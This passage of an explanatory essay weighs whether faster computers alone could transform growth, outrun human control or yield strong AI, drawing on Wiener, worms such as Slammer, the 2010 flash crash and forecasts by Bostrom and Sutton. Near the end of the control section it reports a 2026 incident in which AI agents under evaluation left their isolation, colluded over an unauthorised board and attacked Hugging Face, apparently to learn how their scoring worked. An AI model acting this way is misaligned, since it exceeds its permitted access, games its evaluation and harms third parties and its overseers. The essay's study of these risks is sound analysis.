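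They simulated two cases for the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. But that happens only when machines take over the last tasks that people still do. An economy that reached that point would have something very close to strong AI, so the faster case provides little evidence about what faster computers could do alone.

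The same model sets an even lower ceiling on gains from software than on gains from computing, which had a 5% share. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

Critics think Jones and Tonetti are too cautious. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but he expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the work they can't yet do. Neither side needs to believe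 that faster computers would be enough if machines remained unable to do that work.

### Are the gains late, hidden or still to come?

One possible explanation for this record is that the main benefits of computing have not arrived yet. Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, because they have uses throughout the economy and lead to further inventions. Such technologies tend to take a long time to raise productivity. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but at first many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, after firms had redesigned factories around many small motors.

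Computing followed a similar course, and productivity began to surge about 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that each dollar a firm spends on computer hardware is associated with about ten dollars of extra market value. The hardware may be the small, visible part of a much larger investment in training and reorganisation, which takes years.

The delay while firms adapted to microprocessors explains the Solow paradox quite well, but it is a weaker argument for a transformation by 2050. Microprocessors have already produced one surge in productivity, which lasted about nine years and then faded. A second surge of the same size would raise output per hour by another 14%. If firms again need 24 years to adapt, the computers they buy after 2026 will not bring their full productivity gains until after 2050.

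Others argue that the gains have arrived but are missing from the statistics, because search engines, maps and video calls are free to users and so add little to measured output. This can be true only of the technology that consumers use, and Nordhaus points out that businesses buy 77% of information technology. If free software helps an airline fill its planes, the benefit appears in the airline's productivity.

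Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of US output. Nordhaus assumes, as an upper bound, that official figures understate these products' productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He puts the resulting error for the whole economy at 0.025 points a year, but 2.5% of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. An error of that size would account for about a sixth of the fall in productivity growth after 2004.

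He also estimates the value of the time people spend online. He assumes that 245 million American adults use the internet for an hour and a half a day, that a third of this use is personal, and that each hour is worth $9 more than whatever they would otherwise have done. He arrives at $135 billion for 2015, or 0.7% of output, but his assumptions multiply out to about $400 billion, or 2.2%. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, the larger figure would add about 0.1 points to annual growth.

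Even with both corrections, the missing output is small. To hide explosive growth, the statistics would have to understate growth by more than 25 percentage points every year. Earlier statistics also missed a great deal. Nordhaus cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that inventions such as indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics had far greater unmeasured benefits than information technology. Correcting every period in the same way might make the computer age look worse.

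The most promising objection is that computers' cost share could rise well above the 5% that the calculations above start from. People keep finding new uses for computers, and a technology that took half of all spending would have a much larger effect. The share of computers, software and office equipment in US capital rose more than twentyfold between 1945 and 2000. Nordhaus shows that an elasticity of 1.25 would have raised computers' share from 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000, which he says is almost exactly what happened to consumer spending on them.

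So computing may well be an elastic substitute in some uses, but the effect on growth builds up slowly. In Nordhaus's example, the rising share increases consumption growth from 1.20% to 1.26% a year over the decade. In the formula, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a starting share of 5%, the middle forecast would take computing to about 17% of costs by 2050. Its average contribution to growth would be the 2.8% a year in the table, enough to more than double the present rate for rich countries but less than a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth. In business investment, however, the share of computer hardware was falling by 2012, which is what an elasticity below 1 would produce.

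### Change that output does not show

A technology can change daily life much more than it changes the economy, so growth rates may be a poor measure of how far computing transforms society. American adults spent almost two hours a day online in 2015, about an eighth of their waking lives, according to figures that Nordhaus cites. The internet and smartphones changed how people meet partners, follow the news and find their way around a city. Yet on the corrected estimate, the unmeasured value of all this was about 2% of output.

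Whether this amounts to transformation depends on the standard. Muehlhauser's chart includes several measures other than output, such as life expectancy and political freedom, and the spread of computers fell far short of the industrial revolution on those too. The internet and smartphones are therefore good evidence that large social changes can leave little trace in output, but they give little reason to think faster computers would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

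Military power and surveillance are more plausible exceptions, and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes both. In 2015, before cheap drones became central to the war in Ukraine, Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was replacing people in warfare, and found that pay's share of US defence spending had risen slightly over the previous two decades. Surveillance might need even less money. A government that could afford to transcribe and search every telephone call in the country, using narrow programs that already exist, could profoundly change the country's politics at a cost that would be a tiny share of national output.

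## Whether machines that are fast but not clever could escape control

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) makes the classic argument that a machine's speed alone could make people lose control of it. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was writing before the microprocessor, when computers could just about play a decent game of draughts.

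### Wiener's argument

Wiener thought that a machine's owners would not always be able to interrupt it and change its instructions. Many people believed they would, reasoning that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and so dismissed fears about automation. But machines already worked much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of operations, so they could outdo people at a task without being more intelligent.

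He allowed that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built, but they might not do so until it had finished its task, when criticism could no longer change the outcome. To prevent a disaster, people would have to keep up with the machine while it worked. Otherwise they might lose control "by the very slowness of our human actions", like a driver who can't react in time to avoid a wall.

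An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because the muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are. If a machine acts on its data faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should have turned it off until it is too late. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can step in, its makers must be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

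In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory may run at an ordinary pace, but news of the unsold bottles reaches him even more slowly. Wiener's argument therefore depends on how fast a machine works compared with how fast its owner notices a problem and responds. Faster computers make the problem worse only if the people or systems watching them don't speed up as well.

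Wiener also thought that learning made machines harder to follow. His example was an IBM draughts program that adjusted its own strategy and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it. Learning programs like this belong to reading B, in which fast computers also train narrow systems. The point about speed does not depend on learning, so it applies equally to the conventional programs of reading A.

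### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the draughts program, published a refutation in the journal *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules. The version in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

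Samuel's argument is a fair reply to part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and had warned that machines were getting closer to ruling people. Slaves have aims of their own, but Samuel denied that a machine could have any.

But the bottle factory has no will either, and it still bankrupts its owner by making bottles as he ordered. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* that Pessimists Archive describes, Wiener had already written that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". An obedient machine can therefore do harm before anyone corrects the order. Samuel also made an exception for occasional malfunctions. These may be a nuisance in a slow machine, but a fast one can repeat the same error thousands of times before anyone notices.

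Samuel kept to his view. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) observed that computers had become a million times faster than the brain, but still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. Two decades without a disaster count against Wiener, although few computers at that time could act on the world without a person in between. Wiener was asking whether anyone could stop an accident, so Samuel's complaint about who is to blame for one is beside the point.

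### How much can happen in a reaction time

The argument can be put in a formula for any process that grows by copying itself or feeding on its own results. Let *T* be its doubling time and *r* people's reaction time. As in the hardware forecasts, it grows during that time by a factor of

2^(*r*/*T*)

If people take ten times as long to react as the process takes to double, it will be about 1,000 times as large as when they first noticed it.

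Extra speed has a much stronger effect here than in most of the uses described earlier. In chess, a computer 1,000 times faster looks only a few turns further ahead. But if a process that grows exponentially runs *s* times faster and people react no sooner, the factor by which it grows before they react is raised to the power *s*. The Code Red worm of 2001, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, doubled every 37 minutes, so it roughly tripled in an hour. Running ten times faster, it would have grown about 76,000-fold in that hour, as long as it did not run out of computers to infect.

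The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times, so an automatic defence that reacts in a tenth of the time exactly cancels a tenfold increase in the speed of the attack. Control is therefore most at risk where machines act but still rely on people to notice problems.

The damage from some accidents grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. If a faulty program loses a fixed amount of money every minute, halving the reaction time only halves the loss.

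### The Slammer worm

In January 2003 a worm known as Slammer or Sapphire spread across the internet. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The doubling time held for roughly the first minute, according to SpaceDaily (2003).

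Slammer was a very simple program of 376 bytes, about as much as three lines of text. It picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each, and any machine that received it while running a vulnerable version of Microsoft's database software began to do the same. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a longer article by the same researchers, found that the worm's unknown author had borrowed much of the code and made mistakes in the part that generated random addresses.

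The doubling time follows roughly from their other measurements. In the early phase each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so each copy found a new victim about every 14 seconds. That gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. The measured 8.5 seconds would fit if about 88,000 machines were vulnerable, and Moore and colleagues thought the number might be considerably higher than 75,000.

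Code Red was more than 200 times slower than Slammer because of latency. It had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so each infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Since throughput has improved much faster than latency, programs that don't have to wait for replies are the most likely to act faster than people can respond.

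Starting from one machine, Slammer needed about 16 doublings to reach 75,000, which at 8.5 seconds each would take under two and a half minutes. If the doubling had continued, an administrator who took an hour to respond would have faced growth by a factor with 128 digits, but it could not continue for nearly that long. After about three minutes the worm was trying 55 million addresses a second, and growth slowed because its own traffic had filled the available connections. At the early average rate per machine, 75,000 machines would have tried 300 million addresses a second. Even without this congestion, the worm would soon have spent most of its time on machines it had already infected.

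Many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's packets within an hour, which was quick by human standards. Moore and colleagues found that this reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. By then some cash machines had stopped working, airlines had cancelled flights, and an emergency call centre near Seattle had lost its data-entry terminals. The worm's traffic alone caused these disruptions, as Slammer contained no instructions to do damage.

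Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not conceivably respond to a worm of this speed and that defences had to become automatic. Slammer was also an easy case, because it sent all its packets to a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few important services used. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have caused more harm than the worm. If it had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, experts might have needed hours or days to identify it.

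Yet the owners of these machines had had months to protect them. A security researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had published a patch before anyone made the flaw public. People were too slow to prevent the infections once Slammer was running, but half an hour's work beforehand would have protected a machine completely. People did not stop Code Red either, although it spread more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes and taking about half a day to grow from one machine to the 359,000 it infected.

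### Markets that move faster than traders

Fast, narrow programs make more of the decisions in share trading than in almost any other business. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of the Greek debt crisis when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the CFTC (futures) and the SEC (shares), investigated this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

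According to MarketWatch's summary of the SEC and CFTC report, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual-fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to automatically sell 75,000 E-Minis for about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

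That rule created a feedback loop. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. Over 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At nine per cent of volume, this churning alone allowed the program to sell about 2,400 contracts, roughly twelve times as many as the firms had absorbed. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to trade 75,000 contracts, when people placed some of the orders and the programs took account of price and time.

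At the worst point the E-Mini lost 1.7% in 15 seconds, too fast for anyone to assess. But the whole fall took 13 minutes, and the program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. The company's staff had time to stop it if they had understood what it was doing to the market. They lacked information, like Wiener's ataxia patient, more than they lacked time, like his driver.

The programs did not have to malfunction, either. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, compared trading records from that day with those of the three days before and reported that the high-speed firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Programs that were harmless in a normal market helped to destabilize it when a large seller arrived.

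Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a simpler accident on 1 August 2012. Its engineers had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and the eighth still contained an old routine that the new instructions switched on. The routine sent millions of unwanted orders. Staff misread the problem and made it worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers. Knight lost some $460 million in about 45 minutes, and within months it had agreed to merge with a competitor.

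Most machine-speed disturbances are much smaller. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in individual American shares between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each, the price moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. The pattern of these swings changed at durations below roughly one second, which Johnson and colleagues took as the point where people stop taking part and programs trade only with each other. This is good evidence that parts of the market run without moment-to-moment human supervision, but weak evidence of danger, because most of the swings went unnoticed outside the market.

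Normal trading is faster still. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months of 2015 in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). For a typical large company's shares, firms raced each other to the same trade about once a minute, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading. A person takes around a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is long enough for tens of thousands of such races in a row.

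Nobody can supervise these races while they happen, but the exchange still controls them in an important sense, because it wrote the rules, can change them overnight, and can check the records afterwards. A machine that works faster than people can react is therefore out of control only if it also does something that its rule-makers did not foresee and that people can't put right later.

### Brakes that work at machine speed

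People can also set limits in advance and let a machine enforce them, which is how the flash crash ended. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers detected a danger of cascading sales and stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. That was long enough for new buy orders to arrive, though too short for a fund manager to think. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, although far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market.

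One successful pause can't show that the price would have kept falling without it. The same afternoon also shows how such pauses can fail. Many firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, as MarketWatch reports. This second crisis began at about the time the E-Mini was recovering. Market-wide trading halts already existed, but none was triggered. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from where the shares had started.

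Within weeks the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes. Price bands, which block trades too far from the recent price, later replaced that rule.

Such halts have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015 the American price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and these funds became harder to value because some of their shares were trading while others were not. China introduced a halt for its whole market in January 2016 and dropped it within the week. Investors who saw the threshold approaching hurried to sell before the market closed, so the rule probably made the fall steeper. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, and each time trading resumed without disorder. A halt seems to help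 most when it is short, covers everything that traders might switch to, and comes as a surprise.

More recently, automatic selling deepened a crash in cryptocurrency markets, where no authority could pause all the exchanges together. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. The exchanges' programs then sold the holdings of customers who had borrowed to invest, which pushed prices down further and set off more forced sales. The programs closed about $19 billion of these positions within a day, and some smaller currencies briefly lost most of their value.

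Automatic limits also work only if firms use them. Since 2010 the SEC had required firms like Knight to check orders against preset limits before sending them. Knight had no effective limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, and the SEC later fined it $12 million. A program that stopped trading when the firm's total position passed a maximum would have been trivial to write and could have ended the accident in seconds.

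These brakes don't have to be clever, since they only compare a number with a threshold. But someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, which requires a good idea of what might go wrong. Wiener's advice to get the purpose right before starting the machine also applies to the brake.

### Who can afford to slow down

A firm that adds safety checks to its trading program may lose trading races that last millionths of a second. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that these races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, so no firm has much reason to slow down alone. But an exchange can slow every firm at once. The economist Eric Budish, a coauthor of the estimate, has proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them in a single auction, which would make an advantage of a few microseconds nearly worthless. Trading halts also work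 because the exchange imposes them on every firm, so no firm gains by ignoring them.

A war can't be stopped the way trading can, by closing the exchange. Wiener expected that learning machines might one day control the button in a "push-button war", and thought that simpler automatic systems were probably already in use. The makers of a learning machine would have to train it on war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

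Defence against missiles shows the pressure to automate. If a missile comes over a warship's horizon 25 kilometres away at 900 metres a second, the crew has 28 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down. For decades, navies have therefore carried guns that can track and fire without waiting for an order. Such speed can also lead to fatal mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for threats and shot both down, killing three people. The batteries had human operators, but they trusted the machine and had little time to question it.

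Slow human judgement can be valuable. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system signalled an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. He could not have made that judgement if the response had been automatic.

Faster computers would not necessarily increase the pressure to automate nuclear decisions. A long-range nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach its target however fast computers are, so the time for a decision depends on rockets and geography. Faster processing of the warning data could even leave more of that half-hour for thinking. Computing speed adds more pressure in cyberwar, where attack and defence are both programs. Governments have some shared interest in restraint. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.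 But neither country can easily check what the other's systems do, so if one suspects the other of automating, it has a reason to do the same.

### Accidents and lasting loss of control

In all the civilian cases above, the loss of control was brief and local, and people kept the ability to decide where society is going. American share indices closed about 3% down on the day of the flash crash. Slammer's traffic fell within hours, and owners could remove the worm by restarting the machine and installing Microsoft's patch. Knight did not survive as an independent company, but the market kept operating.

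People recovered in these cases because a narrow program doesn't change its behavior when they act against it. Slammer kept sending identical packets to the same port, so a filter that worked at noon still worked in the evening. Once people understood the program, their slowness was no longer a disadvantage, because the program could not use the extra time to find a way around their defenses.

A fast but unintelligent system could still cause a lasting loss if people could not undo what it did before they had time to react. Wiener's phrase "fast and irrevocable" covers both conditions, since speed leaves people no chance to prevent an action and irrevocability leaves them no chance to repair it. A nuclear missile launch meets both, whereas an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. The danger therefore depends mainly on what people connect the program to, and a modest computer with authority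 to launch weapons is more dangerous than a very fast one that runs payroll.

People could also lose control more slowly, by coming to depend on fast machines. On 20 October 2025, two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases got out of step and together erased the address that customers' software needed. The automatic system could not repair the mistake. Engineers restored the address by hand within about three hours, but related services took most of the day to recover, and many popular websites and apps stopped working in the meantime. Amazon was able to switch off the faulty program, but doing without this kind of automation altogether would have been much harder, because no staff could maintain so many addresses by hand. If more of society came to rely on systems that work too fast for people to take over, people would keep the formal power to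 turn them off, but using it would become more and more disruptive. This worry is plausible, but the accidents so far do not demonstrate it.

An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when machines are broadly capable as well as fast. OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

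The agents resembled Slammer in speed and numbers, but Slammer's copies never exchanged information or changed their approach. General-purpose agents can share what they discover and try another route when one closes, which removes much of the advantage people had over the worm. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. By contrast, administrators had recognised Slammer and begun to block it within an hour.

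## Whether enough speed would produce strong AI

Extra speed might eventually produce strong AI, because one obvious use for a faster computer is to develop more general programs. The forecasts so far assume that computers could become hundreds of times faster without anyone building a machine with general ability.

### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better than a human one in some deeper way. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. To illustrate it, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those years in about nine hours, but it would presumably still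 think like a dog.

The AI researcher Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapted this into the "fast thinking dog" argument. He wrote that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh was arguing against runaway growth in intelligence, but he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, though he thought people might have to program much of it themselves.

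Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves had applied similar reasoning to software in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster" (reposted by the blog alfin2200, 2011), and that people would also have to write smarter programs, which would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they also considered duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, and thought both unlikely by 2045. They blamed a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, objects that the article gives too little evidence that progress will be too slow.

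The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complains in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that Moore's law makes researchers complacent. He points out that the problems processors have to solve also grow, and that software is brittle, so it breaks before it bends.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that nobody has tested the dog argument. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and longer training has helped people with learning disabilities whom others had given up on. A dog might therefore learn decent chess if its lessons lasted thousands of years. He also cites a patient who lacked most of the usual brain tissue but had nearly normal abilities, which suggests that intelligence depends less on particular brain structures than people assume. Finally, he notes that an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s is too slow to recognise live speech but could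 do so if it ran faster.

The processor example works only because programmers have already written speech-recognition software, so the old chip just needs more time to run it. A dog's brain has no such program for chess. The case of the patient with an IQ of 75 shows at most how adaptable a human brain is. Yampolskiy's point about training is stronger, because learning can turn extra time into new abilities. A dog whose brain only runs faster is like a conventional program on a faster chip, but a dog trained for a thousand years is more like a learning system with more data and computing power.

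A general-purpose computer can in principle run any program, including one that thinks like a person, but somebody has to supply the program. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra. With enough paper and patience, this person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person doing the calculations still would not.

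### Speeding up the thinker or the world

Hutter considered how speed affects an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. If the agent and its surroundings speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. If a simulated world and the people in it sped up together, those people would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down.

If only the surroundings speed up, the agent receives more information before each decision but has less time to think about it. A person with slow colleagues would benefit from quicker replies, until the replies arrived faster than the person could read them. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but by its own clock it also waits longer for new information. Hutter suspects that thinking about a limited amount of information eventually stops helping. A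 faster computer in an ordinary laboratory or office is an example of the second case, because its data don't arrive any sooner.

Like Chalmers, Hutter argues that more speed does not necessarily mean more intelligence. But he finds no clear boundary between the two, because many AI programs give better answers when they have more time. A faster chess program, for example, can find better moves in the same amount of time. With unlimited computing, some programs for well-defined search and planning problems would reach the best possible answer. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, many programs stop improving before they reach it.

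His main exception is AIXI, an idealised agent that he devised. With the AI researcher Shane Legg, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They gave each agent *π* the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

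AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. So unlimited computing would be enough for general intelligence, at least by this definition. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI can behave very badly if program length is measured in an unsuitable programming language.

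AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Hutter also described a version that a real computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, so its time per decision grows as *t* × 2^*l*. A computer a million times faster could therefore consider programs only about 20 bits longer, which is less than three letters of text. The theory shows that there is no sharp line between speed and intelligence, but it offers no practical way to turn speed into intelligence.

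Yudkowsky considered how useful speed is for sequential work. Neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so a brain can perform at most about 100 sequential steps a second, although billions of neurons work side by side. A processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. A conversation that had run without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² remarks. Computers had therefore been far faster than brains at sequential steps for a long time without showing general ability.

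In 1996 Yudkowsky thought that faster hardware would drive an intelligence explosion, but by 2013 he had dropped that view and expected better algorithms to matter more. He also noted that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so evolution had produced a large gain in intelligence without an exponential increase in computing power.

Yudkowsky did not rule out a sudden effect from hardware. A nuclear pile can start a chain reaction when someone adds enough identical uranium bricks, and a program that can already improve itself might similarly start improving much faster with a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was, and it would also require a program with the right design.

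### Hardware first, software later

Vinge expected the software to lag behind the hardware. He thought programmers would make many false starts, so they would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain before they produced a self-aware machine. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) expected a shorter lag.

Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at about 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. Moravec's estimate, based on how much computing it takes to imitate the retina, was 10¹⁴. Bostrom calculated that the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

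Bostrom proposed creating the software by copying the brain's basic principles. The cortex looks much the same across different areas and species, and one area can often take over another's work. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets, the part of the brain that normally handles sound learned to respond to sights. This suggested that the brain relies on a few general learning rules, which would be easier to copy than a separate inherited design for every skill. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that scientists would know enough about those rules in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He blamed AI's earlier failures on computers that were only as powerful as an insect's brain.

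Bostrom's hardware forecast was accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and China's Sunway TaihuLight came within 10% of the higher one in 2016. But neuroscience had not provided the software by 2012. Instead, three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest that year with AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained by backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Bostrom had written that this method did not scale well beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. AlexNet had about 650,000, and researchers soon trained much larger networks the same way.

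So Bostrom was right that better hardware would revive machine learning, but wrong about where the software would come from. The same history is stronger evidence against Allen and Greaves, because developers built today's general-purpose models without first understanding human cognition. Bostrom, however, was making a case for early superintelligence rather than giving his best forecast, and in 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

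The most literal way to "copy nature's solution", as Bostrom puts it in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, is to scan a brain and simulate it. According to his 2005 postscript, the Swiss Blue Brain project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time with about 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. At that rate, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. (Bostrom gives a tenth of this, which would be about right for the cortex alone.) The 200,000 AI chips in Colossus already have a combined theoretical peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second.

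Brain emulation is probably limited more by missing measurements of the brain than by hardware. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection responds and how it changes with experience, and faster computers can't supply those measurements.

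### Search and learning

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument that computing power drives progress in AI. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use much more of it soon performs better.

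*The Bitter Lesson* describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls. The breakthrough comes from using more computing for search and learning, the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The lesson is bitter because these methods beat the approaches researchers preferred.

Search is useful for a limited range of problems. It works in chess because the rules define every legal move and what counts as a win. Someone running a school or negotiating a treaty has neither a complete list of possible moves nor a reliable test for success. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods combined with computing power keep outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the pattern to hold.

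Learning can make search more widely useful by teaching a program which possibilities are worth considering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported tests of its o1 language model on a mathematics contest for American school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each and a second learned system helped to choose the best. The model did not change, so the improvement came from extra computing and a way to use it. Making 1,000 attempts instead of one takes about 1,000 times as much computing, which is roughly the increase that a fixed budget will buy by 2050 under the middle forecast. Mathematics suits this method unusually well, however, because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

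Extra computing during training can do more, including giving a model abilities that a smaller one lacks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 of different sizes to predict the next piece of text, using the same amount of text for each. They then tested the models, which nobody had programmed to add, on sums with two-digit numbers after showing them a few examples. The version with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, got about half the sums right. The version with 175 billion parameters, which took about 13 times as much computing to train, got nearly all of them right.

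This is the best counterexample to the dog argument, because more computing gave the same kind of system a skill it had largely lacked. But the researchers had to choose a design that could learn the skill and give it suitable text to learn from. A payroll program given 13 times as much computing would not have gained a new skill.

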